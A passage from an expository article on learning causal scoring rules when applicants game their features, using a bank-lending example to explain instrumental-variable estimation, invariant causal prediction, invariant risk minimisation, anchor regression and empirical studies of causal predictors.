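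With several features, the bank uses a standard technique called two-stage least squares:

1. Regress the features on the rules' weights. This gives Ω, a matrix of how much each feature changes on average when each weight rises by one unit.
2. Regress the outcome on the weights. This gives λ, the average change in the outcome when each weight rises by one unit.
3. Estimate the causal coefficients as Ω<sup>−1</sup>λ.

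Suppose that raising the weight on education by one unit leads applicants to earn three more years' worth of certificates but doesn't change their capacity. The estimated coefficient is zero divided by three, so the bank learns that education is non-causal. Dividing is enough here because each weight affects only one feature. The bank needs the matrix inverse when one kind of effort changes several features, as when an evening course leads to both a certificate and a better job.

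The estimate gets more accurate as the number of applicants T grows. If the bank draws each of m weights independently with variance σ², Harris and colleagues prove that, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors, the error is at most of the order of

√m / (σ²√T)

This bound halves with four times as many applicants or twice the variance in the weights. The proof requires that people can change every feature. A more general bound covers rules that the bank did not randomise. It depends on the combination of weights for which the rules and features moved together least. For example, a bank that has only changed its weight on income learns nothing about the effect of education.

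This is a worst-case guarantee. In the example with income alone, the standard error is approximately 1/(σ√T), so reducing the variation in the weights increases the error less than the bound implies. The bank still needs many more applicants when the weights vary less. For a standard error of 0.05, it needs about 1,600 applicants if the weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 40,000 if the standard deviation is 0.1.

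### The admissions experiment

Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated university applicants. They started from a real dataset of 1,000 students with scores on the SAT (a standardised admissions test), high-school grade averages and college grade averages. Ordinary regression on this dataset gives SAT scores a small positive weight, which the paper reports as 0.15 college grade points per 100 SAT points in one place and 0.085 in another. For the simulation, they set the true effect of SAT scores to zero and that of the high-school average to 0.5.

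They then added a hidden common cause. Before making any effort, disadvantaged applicants had SAT scores of about 800, compared with 1,000 for advantaged ones, and lower high-school averages. They also needed more effort to improve either feature, and their college grades were one point lower for reasons that neither feature captured. In each of 5,000 rounds, an applicant responded to a randomly drawn rule.

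Ordinary regression wrongly estimated that 100 more SAT points would raise a student's college average by about 0.05, and this bias did not shrink as more applicants arrived. Two-stage least squares converged to the true effects, with its error falling at a rate of about 1/√T, as the theory predicts. All results were averages over ten runs.

The researchers generated the responses and outcomes from their own linear model, so the experiment confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold but provides no evidence about whether SAT scores affect college grades. They also varied the SAT weight far more than a university could, drawing it from a normal distribution so wide that more than a third of applicants faced a rule penalising higher scores. They say that a decision maker could instead make small changes to a reasonable rule. This is true in principle, but it would require many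 more applicants for the same accuracy.

### What the causal slope is worth

Suppose the bank now knows both slopes, 1.5 from past borrowers and 1 from its experiment. How applicants respond determines which slope predicts better. The table shows the average squared error of each, assuming applicants respond to whichever slope the bank deploys.

| Situation | Slope 1.5 | Causal slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
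| No response | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Everyone raises income by the slope | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| The same, with the intercept re-centred | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Responses vary (v = 0.44), re-centred | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Responses vary (v = 1), re-centred | 1.31 | 1.00 |

If no one responds to the model, the regression slope predicts better because it uses the correlation between income and background. When the bank deploys the model with this slope, everyone raises their income by 1.5 units. The model then predicts a gain of 2.25 in capacity, but the real gain is 1.5. Every prediction is 0.75 too high, which adds 0.56 to the squared error.

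The bank can easily fix this mistake, however. It will notice that borrowers have less capacity on average than it predicted, and it can subtract 0.75 from every prediction. This correction, the re-centred intercept in the table, brings the error back to 0.75. So if everyone responds equally, the bank does better to keep the regression slope and correct the average, which requires no causal knowledge.

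A single correction no longer works when some people respond more than others. Suppose that each applicant raises their income by the slope times a personal multiplier, which averages 1, has variance v and is unrelated to background. For a re-centred rule with slope s, the error is

0.75 + (1.5 − s)² + v · s²(1 − s)²

The 0.75 is unavoidable noise. The middle term is the error from ignoring what can be inferred about background from income, and the last term is the error from misjudging how much the unequal responses raised people's capacity. With the regression slope, the error is 0.75 + 0.5625v, which exceeds the causal slope's error of 1 when v is above 0.44.

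If half the applicants do not respond and the others respond twice as strongly as average, v is 1. The regression slope then has an error of 1.31, and the causal slope has an error of 1. A slope of about 1.19 lowers the error to 0.90, because it keeps some of the information about background with less error from the responses than the regression slope. Harris and colleagues also use their causal estimates to search for such compromises. The causal slope's error stays at 1 however applicants respond, so the bank can use it without knowing v.

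Refitting an ordinary regression to the latest applicants after each response would not lead the bank to the causal slope. If v is 1, the slope settles at about 1.20, which is close to the most accurate slope in this example but overstates the effect of income by a fifth.

### Repeated refitting without hidden common causes

Refitting is enough under different assumptions. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) assume that everything affecting the outcome apart from the observed features is noise that averages zero at every value of the features. This rules out hidden common causes, so ordinary regression can fail only because the features are too strongly correlated in the past data.

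If every past borrower's income equalled their education, measured on suitable scales, a rule that used only income would fit the data as well as one that used only education or any mixture of the two. If the bank then deployed a mixture and applicants bought certificates, their measured education would rise but their income and capacity to repay would not. At its next refit, the bank would therefore give education a weight close to zero.

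In the model of Bechavod and colleagues, each applicant has a limited budget and spends all of it on the feature that raises the score most per unit of cost. After each batch of applicants, the bank refits its scoring rule by least squares on all the data so far. It can learn a feature's coefficient only if applicants change that feature, and it may never lead them to change some features.

Suppose that two features have true coefficients of 1 and 2, and that everyone starts with zero on both and can raise one of them by one unit. If the bank's initial rule gives more weight to the feature with the coefficient of 1, everyone raises that one. The bank learns its coefficient exactly but sees no variation in the other feature. Many rules fit the data, and a common convention is to choose the one with the smallest weights, which gives the untested feature a weight of zero. Nobody then has a reason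 to change that feature, so the bank never discovers that its coefficient is twice as large.

Bechavod and colleagues break the tie differently, by adding a large weight in directions that the data have not yet covered. The added weight does not affect how well the rule fits past applicants, but it gives new applicants a reason to change an untested feature. With d features, applicants have changed all of them after at most d batches, and the estimates then approach the true coefficients as the batches get larger.

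The researchers rejected the simpler plan of rewarding one feature at a time because a bank may not want to lend blindly just to learn. Their tie-breaking rule doesn't entirely avoid this problem, since a bank using it would sometimes publish a rule with a large weight on a feature it knows nothing about. Its predictions for people who then changed that feature could be far off.

*Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) describes how an institution can find the causal graph by publishing a sequence of rules and observing how people's features shift in response. In this model, features can affect one another, and some can be effects of the outcome. In the paper's example of doctoral admissions, studying mathematics improves both research ability and test scores, while recommendation letters only reflect research ability.

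When costs grow roughly with the square of the change, Yan and colleagues need n rounds for n variables. For a wider class of costs, they need at most n(n − 1)/2 rounds, or 45 for ten variables, if the graph is additive. When costs are linear, the graph may be impossible to identify. Like Miller and colleagues' reduction, these methods start from a graph with known links but unknown directions, and they assume no hidden common causes. They also assume that applicants understand the causal graph better than the institution does.

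### Hidden causes that people can change

Harris and colleagues allow hidden common causes, but only ones that stay fixed when people respond, such as the family an applicant grew up in. In the model of Shavit and colleagues, people's actions can alter hidden causes as well as visible features. The rule then affects the outcome through those hidden causes too, so it is no longer a valid instrument.

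In Shavit and colleagues' car insurance example, buying a new car improves safety by two units and getting a motorcycle licence worsens it by one, once the resulting changes in driving are counted. If the insurer varied its rewards and used two-stage least squares, it would therefore estimate coefficients of 2 and −1, but the true direct effects are 0 and 1.

More data would not solve the problem. Harris and colleagues give an extreme case in which a hidden feature always equals a visible one. If each has a coefficient of 1, the outcomes are the same as if the visible feature had a coefficient of 2 and the hidden one had a coefficient of 0.

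Shavit and colleagues therefore recover causal coefficients only when every feature that affects the outcome is visible. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Publish no rule, and measure how people's features vary on their own.
2. Reward each feature in turn, and measure how people respond.
3. Use these measurements to choose the single rule whose responses will be most informative.
4. Deploy that rule and run an ordinary regression on the results.

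This takes a number of rounds proportional to the number of features. It helps most when some features barely vary independently in the original data, because the chosen rule gives people a reason to change their features in ways that were missing from that data.

Even when some features are hidden, the insurer can find out which rule improves driver safety most. It first measures the average outcome with no rewards, then rewards each visible feature separately and records how much the average changes. With d visible features this takes d + 1 rounds, or the insurer can test the rules at the same time on different groups of customers. It does not need to know what the hidden features are or how many there are. In the example, it would learn to reward car ownership, charge more for motorcycle licences and ignore minivans.

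These total effects last only as long as people keep responding in the same way. If customers found a way to register as car owners without buying a car to protect, the reward would no longer make them drive more carefully. A bank faces a similar problem if applicants raise their incomes by moving away from relatives who would have helped them repay. An instrument would then estimate the combined effect of earning more and losing that help, which predicts the results of such moves but not of a pay rise alone.

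### Applying these methods to real decisions

Lending also violates the conditions for an instrument in more ordinary ways. The rule a bank is testing affects repayment directly unless the bank keeps interest rates and other loan terms separate from it. Past changes to a bank's rules are not necessarily valid instruments. If the bank became stricter during a recession, the recession also worsened the prospects of applicants who faced the stricter rule.

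Harris and colleagues assume that the decision maker sees everyone's outcome, but a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Suppose that applicants' baselines are −1, 0 or +1 in equal numbers, that o is half the baseline on average, and that the bank lends only to people whose final income is at least 6. Among applicants who face a weight of 1, only those with a baseline of +1 get loans, and they average an income of 6 and a capacity of 6.5. Among applicants who face a weight of 2, those with baselines of 0 and +1 get loans, and they average an income of 6.5 and a capacity of 6.75. Average capacity is 0.25 higher in the second group of borrowers and average income is 0.5 higher, so the bank would estimate a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 1.

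*Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (2023) studies this kind of selection when several decision makers choose from the same applicants. It proposes conditions that a regulator could impose on the decision makers so that they can recover the causal coefficients from observational data. The analysis assumes that applicants all respond in the same way and that their behaviour is linear.

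All of this work on coefficients makes the strong assumption that effects are linear. Horowitz and Rosenfeld note that the methods of Harris et al. and Bechavod et al. apply only to regression, where the model predicts a number, and not to classification. Even in regression, a straight line can be misleading. For example, if each extra unit of income raises capacity by one up to an income of 6 and lowers it by one after that because of exhaustion, an experiment that moves people from 5 to 6 gives a coefficient of 1, while one that moves them from 5 to 7 gives zero.

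Methods for curved relations exist, but they have their own difficulties. *Towards causal effect estimation with learned instrument representations* (2026) follows the common approach of assuming that hidden common causes only add to the outcome. This rules out hidden causes that make income matter more for some people than for others. Recovering the curve is also ill-posed, so small errors in the data can produce large errors in the estimated curve.

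Harris and colleagues also assume that applicants know the rule fully and respond to it rationally, with effort costs that grow quadratically, and they say that decision makers should check these assumptions before relying on the estimates. Some ignorance of the rule would be harmless. If only a random half of the applicants in the coin-flip example noticed the rule, average incomes and average capacities would each be 4.5 and 5 instead of 5 and 6. The ratio would still be 1, although the bank would need more applicants to estimate it precisely.

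False reports cause more trouble than ignorance does. Bechavod and colleagues stress that their method relies on real changes to features, because false reports don't affect the outcome. If half of every reported rise in income were invented, the bank would estimate a coefficient of 0.5, understating the effect of income.

A bank may also have reasons not to randomise its rules at all. Two applicants with the same income and background would get different scores by chance, and the one who faced a high weight on education might spend money on certificates that help nobody. This is hard to reconcile with one reason for wanting causal coefficients, that they treat similar people alike. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that random rules may seem unfair and suggest keeping the variation within limits acceptable in the setting. Less variation per applicant means that more applicants have to take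 part, as the figures of 1,600 and 40,000 show.

A bank could treat applicants more equally by applying one rule to everyone each month and changing it at random between months. But two years of lending would provide only 24 independent rules, and a few bad months for the economy could easily coincide with high weights by chance. The bank would also have to wait for the loans to come due. A lender with three-month loans could complete several rounds in a year, but a mortgage lender might wait a decade to learn the effect of a single rule. Shavit and colleagues say that their methods make most sense when outcomes follow decisions quickly, and that accuracy falls substantially while the decision maker is experimenting.

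## Finding invariant features by comparing environments

A bank that has records from several regions or periods may be able to avoid experimenting on applicants. It can look for features whose relation to repayment has been the same in all of these environments and predict from those alone. It doesn't need a causal graph or an explanation of why the environments differ.

### Invariant causal prediction

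Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure. It relies on a property of direct causes. Among people with the same values on all the direct causes, the outcome has the same distribution in every environment, unless something has changed the process that produces the outcome. A subset of features without this property can't be the complete set of direct causes. The faster of the paper's two versions has four steps:

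1. List every subset of the features, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, regress the outcome on those features, using the data from all environments together.
3. Test whether the prediction errors have the same mean and the same variance in every environment, and reject the subset if they don't.
4. Report the features that appear in every subset that passed.

Suppose the bank lends in two regions. In both regions, capacity equals income plus background, and background has a variance of 1. Incomes average 4 in the first region and 5 in the second. Education equals two years plus background plus noise. The noise has a variance of 1 in the first region and 3 in the second, because many people in the second take free evening classes for reasons unrelated to their background.

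| Features used | Best prediction in region 1 | Best prediction in region 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | fails |
| Income | income | income | passes |
| Education | 4 + ½ × (education − 2) | 5 + ¼ × (education − 2) | fails |
| Both | income + ½ × (education − 2) | income + ¼ × (education − 2) | fails |

Only income passes, so the procedure reports income as a cause.

If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, the procedure reports a non-causal feature at most 5% of the time. This is because the true set of direct causes passes at least 95% of the time, and whenever it does, the features common to all the passing subsets must belong to it. The 5% limit holds even if the environments hardly differ, but the procedure may then report few causes or none. The next table shows what happens when the two regions differ in only one respect.

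| Features used | Both differ | Only incomes differ | Only the noise in education differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | fails | fails | passes |
| Income | passes | passes | passes |
| Education | fails | fails | fails |
| Both | fails | passes | fails |
| Reported causes | income | income | none |
| Best-predicting subset that passes | income | both | income |

When only the noise in education differs, capacity has the same distribution in both regions, so the empty subset passes and no feature appears in every passing subset. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with normally distributed noise, the procedure finds all the direct causes if the environments differ enough. For example, it is enough if each feature changes on its own in some environment, or if a second environment changes the noise in every feature at once.

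A bank mainly wants good predictions, so it might prefer the last row of the table, the passing subset that predicts best. This avoids relying on the reported causes, which can be incomplete and therefore may not have a stable relation with the outcome. But when only incomes differ, the best-predicting subset includes education, which applicants can game.

A subset can also pass because the bank has too little data to notice a change. The bank needs about 55 borrowers in each region to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that the weight on education is ½ in one region and ¼ in the other. If the variance of the noise were only a fifth higher in the second region, it would need about 1,900. With too little data, invariant causal prediction reports fewer causes, whereas a bank that picks the best-predicting subset becomes more likely to keep education.

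Another practical problem is that the number of subsets doubles with each added feature and exceeds a million for twenty features. Peters and colleagues suggest first discarding features that get no weight in a regression on the pooled data.

### Environments as instruments

So far, background has not affected income. When it does, the standard procedure can reject every subset, including the true one. This happens if the bank treats the two weights on income in the earlier coin-flip experiment as separate environments. The regression slope is 1.5 in both groups, but the line is half a point lower in the second, so income alone fails the test, as does the empty subset.

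Peters and colleagues propose a weaker requirement for such cases. They multiply the feature by a coefficient, subtract the result from the outcome, and look for the coefficient that gives the remainder the same distribution in every environment. The remainder may be correlated with the feature. Average income and average capacity are both 5 in the first group and both 6 in the second, so only a coefficient of 1 gives the remainder the same average in both groups. This is the causal coefficient, which two-stage least squares also finds.

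The weaker requirement can be enough where two-stage least squares fails. For instance, a single change of environment can reveal the coefficients of many features if it adds independent random variation to all of them, even if their averages stay the same. But finding the coefficients is computationally difficult, because ordinary regression no longer gives the right candidates to test.

### Invariant risk minimisation

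Testing subsets of features makes sense only if each feature is meaningful on its own. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues looked for a method that also works for inputs such as image pixels, which individually mean little. They describe a classifier that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture around them and then fails on cows photographed on a beach.

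Their method, invariant risk minimisation or IRM, learns a transformation Φ of the inputs and a predictor w that uses the transformed inputs. With R<sub>e</sub> as the average error in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σ R<sub>e</sub>(w ∘ Φ) over all environments e, where w must be the best predictor on top of Φ in every environment

This is hard to solve because each condition is itself an optimisation problem. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the conditions with a penalty:

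minimise Σ [ R<sub>e</sub>(Φ) + λ · (the derivative of R<sub>e</sub>(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

In this version, Φ is the whole prediction and w is a number that scales it. The penalty is zero if no small rescaling would reduce the error in any environment. A larger λ puts more emphasis on invariance relative to accuracy.

In the example where the regions differ in both respects, suppose the bank predicts income + t × (education − 2). An ordinary regression on the pooled data gives t = ⅓. Scaling the predictions up would then reduce the error in the first region, while scaling them down would reduce it in the second. The derivatives of the squared error with respect to this scaling are −2t(1 − 2t) and −2t(1 − 4t), which are both zero only at t = 0. A large λ therefore pushes the weight on education towards zero.

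IRM also allows some differences between environments that invariant causal prediction does not. If background varied more in the second region, the errors of the income-only rule would have a larger variance there, and income would fail the invariant causal prediction test. IRM with squared error would still accept income, because it requires only that the average outcome at each prediction stay the same.

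### How many environments IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that the method often fails to find the invariant features. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the outcome, while the relation of others varies between environments. They assumed unlimited data from every environment, so more data from the same environments would not fix these failures.

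If everything is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than d<sub>e</sub> environments. With d<sub>e</sub> or fewer, it relies on the unstable features, because some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training error than the best invariant one.

This is because changes in several unstable features can cancel out. Suppose the bank also counts an applicant's references, which reflect background but don't affect repayment. On average, one unit of background brings one more year of education and half a reference in the first region, and half a year and one reference in the second. Neither feature has a stable relation to background, but their sum rises by 1.5 per unit of background in both regions. If the noise is also the same in both, a rule that uses the sum looks invariant. A third region, where a unit of background brings half a year and half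 a reference, would reveal the problem. Testing subsets would reveal it with two regions, because the separate weights on education and references differ between the regions.

A bank with 30 features that applicants could game would therefore need at least 31 sufficiently different environments under this model. Even 31 might not be enough if the relations are non-linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that is almost identical to the best invariant one on the training data and almost optimal under the IRM penalty. In environments far enough from the training ones, this predictor behaves like an ordinary model on nearly all inputs. If the unstable correlations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. The same failures affect several alternatives to IRM.

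The choice of loss function can cause a different failure, as Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) show in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*. In their example, a causal feature predicts a yes-or-no outcome with 75% accuracy in every environment. A non-causal feature matches the outcome 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in three training environments. If IRM's loss counts only errors, IRM accepts the non-causal feature, because predicting that the outcome matches it makes the fewest errors of any rule based on that feature in all three. In a new environment where the feature matches the outcome only 20% of the time, accuracy falls to 20%. IRM's original criterion would reject the feature under a loss that scores predicted probabilities, such as squared error.

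### Anchor regression

The methods so far are meant to remove unstable relations completely. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) proposed a method for linear models that lets the bank choose how much protection it wants. It uses an anchor, a variable from outside the system that shifts the features. The anchor could be the applicant's region or the rule the applicant faced.

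If r is the prediction error and A the anchor, anchor regression chooses the weights that minimise

E[ (r − E[r | A])² ] + γ · E[ (E[r | A])² ]

The first term is the variation in errors within environments. The second is the variation in the average error between environments, multiplied by γ. When γ is 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is ordinary regression. As γ grows, the method penalises differences in average error between environments more heavily, and its solution approaches that of two-stage least squares.

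In the coin-flip experiment, for a weight of s on income, the objective is

0.75 + (1.5 − s)² + (γ/4)(1 − s)²

and the best weight is s = (6 + γ)/(4 + γ). The two groups' average incomes were each half a unit from the overall average. Minimising this objective is the same as minimising the largest error over all income shifts of up to √γ times that half unit, if the bank doesn't refit its model.

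| γ | Weight on income | Income shifts covered | Largest error within that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | none | 0.75 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 1.40 | up to 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.25 | up to 1 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 1.10 | up to 2 | 0.95 |
| unlimited (two-stage least squares) | 1.00 | any size | 1.00 |

If incomes shift by two units, the ordinary regression weight of 1.4 has an error of 1.40, and the weight of 1.1 has an error of 0.95. The weight of 1.1 has a smaller error than the causal coefficient for any shift of less than three units. The guarantee also covers uneven shifts, as long as they are unrelated to background and their average square stays within the limit.

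Anchor regression protects against shifts even if the anchor is not a valid instrument, for example because the region also affects repayment directly. But in that case, the weight for very large γ is no longer the causal coefficient.

A bank that faces strategic responses will find it hard to choose γ, because the size of the shift depends on the weight the bank deploys. The guarantee is also limited to the kinds of shift that the anchor produced. If the anchor has never moved education separately from background, increasing γ does not protect the bank from certificates.

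### Deployed models as environments

A bank that replaces its model every year could treat the period under each model as an environment. Kühne and colleagues describe earlier work by Bogdan Kulynych in which the deployed model is a variable in the causal graph, with arrows to the features but none to the outcome. If this graph is right, the bank can compare periods as it compares regions.

In practice, other things also change between one model and the next. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies data that shift partly in response to the deployed model and partly for outside reasons. Outside changes can help in finding invariant features. A general rise in wages changes incomes but not how likely someone with a given income is to repay, so it gives the bank another environment to compare. A recession that lowers everyone's ability to repay at a given income is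 a problem, because even the true causes of repayment then fail the invariance test.

Comparing periods is also misleading if the bank sees outcomes only for the people it approves. In the earlier table of six applicants, one third of those who earn 4 repay, and two thirds of those who earn 5 do. Suppose the bank first lends to everyone and then requires two years of education, and nobody changes their features. Under the new rule it lends only to B, C, E and F, so the observed repayment rates rise to one half and 100%.

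The relation between income and repayment seems to have changed, although no applicant behaved differently. Among borrowers with the same income and education, the repayment rate is the same under both rules. With enough similar borrowers, the test would therefore reject income alone and accept income with education. The bank could avoid this mistake by lending to a small random sample of applicants regardless of its rule and running the test only on them.

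### A feature nobody had reason to game

Suppose the bank has used only income until now, so applicants have had no reason to buy certificates. Suppose also that the bank's regions and periods differ only in income. Income and education together then pass the invariance test, because an extra year of education indicates half a point of background in every environment.

The rule using both features has an average squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for income alone. A bank that wants the invariant subset that predicts best therefore chooses both. IRM also gives education a weight of ½, since this weight has no penalty in any environment and gives the lowest error. Anchor regression, with the region or period as its anchor, gives the same weight for every γ above zero.

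Once the bank deploys the rule, half of the applicants buy four years' worth of certificates, for reasons unrelated to their background. This raises each buyer's predicted capacity by two points but doesn't change their true capacity. The average squared error rises from 0.5 to 2.5. Correcting the average prediction reduces the error to 1.5, which is still higher than if the bank had ignored education.

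A regression on the new data gives education a weight of only one sixth, so a test that includes this period rejects the rule. But by then the bank has already made the loans. If it switches to a feature that nobody has gamed yet, such as the number of references, the same thing can happen again.

Kühne and colleagues describe a real example from credit scoring in the United States. Scoring models counted accounts that an applicant was authorised to use but not liable for. Companies began charging applicants to be added to a stranger's old, well-maintained account, without receiving a card. The account's good history then appeared in the applicant's record, although their repayment behaviour hadn't changed. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that adding one such account moves 28% of subprime borrowers and 35% of near-prime borrowers into a higher credit-quality segment. Records from before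 companies sold this service could not have shown how the feature would behave afterwards.

Invariant causal prediction would have avoided the mistake in the loan example, because it identifies only income as a cause when the environments differ only in applicants' incomes. Its guarantee doesn't require past environments to contain every future kind of gaming, but it may identify too few causes to predict well. A bank could also exclude any feature it believes applicants can change without affecting repayment, but this requires some of the causal knowledge that comparing environments was supposed to replace. Alternatively, the bank could first reward education for a small random group of applicants, which would create the missing environment and cost less than deploying the rule for everyone.

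The size of past changes matters as well as their kind. In simulations by Góis and colleagues, rules tuned to one manipulation budget made more errors under a larger one, so having some gaming in the past data is not always enough.

### Testing invariant predictors against an opponent

Kühne and colleagues tested invariant predictors in a game where a leader publishes a predictor and a follower then changes some of the features. Their preferred set of features, called the stable blanket, includes the direct causes of the outcome, any effects of the outcome that the follower can't influence, even indirectly, and the other causes of those effects. For a bank, the blanket might include a utility company's record of late payments, if applicants cannot alter it.

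For any fixed change by the follower, a predictor based on the stable blanket is at least as accurate as one based on the direct causes. Kühne and colleagues prove that this also holds when the follower responds to the predictor, provided the follower wants either to maximise the leader's error or to get a better prediction at the lowest cost. For other goals, the predictor based on the direct causes can be more accurate.

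The researchers first simulated followers who used a neural network to choose their changes, and averaged the results over ten runs. In a linear model, the errors of the predictors based on direct causes and on the stable blanket stayed constant however large the changes could be, and the stable blanket predictor was always the more accurate of the two. A predictor that used every feature did well against small changes, but its error rose sharply as the limit on changes increased. In a non-linear model the ranking was similar, but the errors of the two invariant predictors were no longer constant, partly because a follower can move people into regions where the leader had little training data and its estimates are poor.

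A second experiment used a light tunnel, a physical device with a coloured light source and sensors at three positions. The task was to predict a yes-or-no label based on the first infrared sensor. The follower tried to lower the average prediction by changing how the infrared and visible-light sensors at the third position behaved. It received 500 observations to help it choose from up to 49 settings.

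The leader had data from three training environments and no causal graph. Its method averages over feature subsets that pass an invariance test and predict well. Only one subset did both here, and it contained the light source's colour settings and both sensors at the second position. Once the follower could choose from about five or more settings, the resulting predictor tied for the lowest error with one that used the same features by design. The follower lowered the average prediction only against the predictor that used every feature, which also had the highest error when the follower had many settings to choose from.

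Relying on a partial causal graph published for the device would have led to a worse choice of features. The graph implies that the leader should use only the colour settings, but these gave a higher error under the reference setting than the larger subset found by comparing environments. The training data contradicted some of the independencies that the graph implied, probably because background light affected several sensors at once.

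The light tunnel was a favourable test in one respect, because the relation between the sensors at the third position and the label already varied among the training environments, so the leader's method could reject those sensors. Kühne and colleagues acknowledge that a subset that is invariant in training may not stay invariant after deployment, so even unlimited data from past environments doesn't guarantee that their method finds the stable blanket.

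## What is lost and gained by dropping non-causal features

Dropping education from a bank's model makes its predictions worse if nobody games the model and better if enough applicants buy certificates. An example with a single feature shows how much gaming it takes before dropping the feature improves predictions.

### The cost with one feature

Suppose all applicants earn the same and differ only in background, u, which has a variance of 1. The bank wants to predict u from z, an applicant's years of education beyond two:

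z = u + noise + w · m

The noise also has a variance of 1. The last term is gaming. Applicants buy certificates in proportion to w, the weight that the bank puts on z, and m is a personal multiplier with variance v that is unrelated to background. The bank predicts w · z and re-centres its predictions after the response, so only uneven gaming adds to the error. The average squared error is

error = (1 − w)² + w² + v · w⁴

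The first term is the part of background that the prediction leaves out, the second is the noise in education, and the third is gaming. In the third term, w appears to the fourth power because a higher weight makes people game more and makes the bank rely more on the gamed feature.

Dropping education means setting w to zero, which gives an error of 1. A regression on past borrowers, who had no reason to game, gives a weight of 0.5 and an error of 0.5 + 0.0625v. Without gaming, dropping education therefore doubles the error. The regression weight is worse only when v exceeds 8, which means gaming adds more variation to education than there was originally. In the earlier case where half the applicants bought four years' worth of certificates, v was 16 and the regression weight gave an error of 1.5.

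A bank that knows v can do better than either. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives the condition for the best weight:

w + v · w³ = ½

At v = 8, the best weight is about 0.295 and the error is 0.64. The best weight is never zero, because a very small weight gives people almost no reason to game the feature. Even at v = 100, a weight of 0.15 gives an error of 0.80. So a bank that knows how strongly people will game the feature always loses accuracy by dropping it.

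The table shows what happens when the bank chooses its weight for one value of v and applicants turn out to have another.

| Weight on education | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 8 | v = 20 | v = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (dropped) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (best for v = 0) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 6.75 |
| 0.424 (best for v = 1) | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 1.16 | 3.74 |
| 0.295 (best for v = 8) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 1.34 |

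Keeping the feature with weight w gives a lower error than dropping it as long as v is below 2(1 − w)/w³. That limit is about 15 for the weight tuned to v = 1 and about 55 for the weight tuned to v = 8. Combining the limit with the condition for the best weight shows that the true v must always be more than four times the planned v before dropping is better. Dropping therefore protects against badly underestimating v. It adds at most 0.5 to the error in this example, while the error it prevents has no upper limit. Such underestimates are plausible, since banks rarely know future applicants' budgets.

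When a bank uses a cut-off, the formula underestimates the error from using education, because the people who fall short have the most reason to buy certificates and many of them have weak backgrounds.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

Real data give an idea of how much accuracy predictors lose when they use only causal features. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared such predictors with ordinary models on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several environments, such as racial groups in the diabetes task, so the researchers could train a model in some and test it in another.

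They sorted the features by hand, using published research, government sources and a medical practitioner's advice. They counted a feature as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A wider "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affect the outcome and features that may both affect it and be affected by it. For diabetes, the strict set contained sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis also changes how people eat and what they weigh. They treated high blood pressure and heart disease as effects of diabetes.

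Models that used every available feature had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in all 16 tasks, both in the training environments and in the new one. Models that used the arguably causal features came second, and those that used only the strictly causal features came last. In seven tasks, the strictly causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

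In seven tasks, Nastl and Hardt found that models with all features lost clearly less accuracy than causal models when moved to a new environment. The strictly causal model had the smaller drop only in a task on hospital deaths, because it predicted the more common outcome. In all five tasks with known effects of the outcome, adding those effects to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment.

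Automated methods did not help either. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, IRM and four related methods never improved on ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of the six tasks on which it was tested. Another standard algorithm for finding causes listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

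The researchers surely made some mistakes when sorting the features by hand, so they checked whether a different selection would have changed the result. They removed causal features and added other features one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost no subset beat the full set of features in the new environment. The exceptions came from the task of predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exceptions do not favour causal predictors.

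Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple explanation. If environments differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best predictor in one environment is also the best in every other, whatever the causal graph. A flexible model with many features may come close to that predictor. They think the assumptions behind the theory of causal prediction rarely hold in data of this kind, but they do not claim to have refuted the theory. Their synthetic experiments confirmed that causal features give the best accuracy in a new environment only after a strong shift.

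### The dispute over what the tasks tested

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the features labelled causal were often the unstable ones. For the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal-only and full models, they examined the original study's plots of how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between environments. In the income task, place of birth and race were labelled causal, but their relation to the outcome changed a great deal, while that of many non-causal features hardly changed. A model with all the features could rely on the stable ones.

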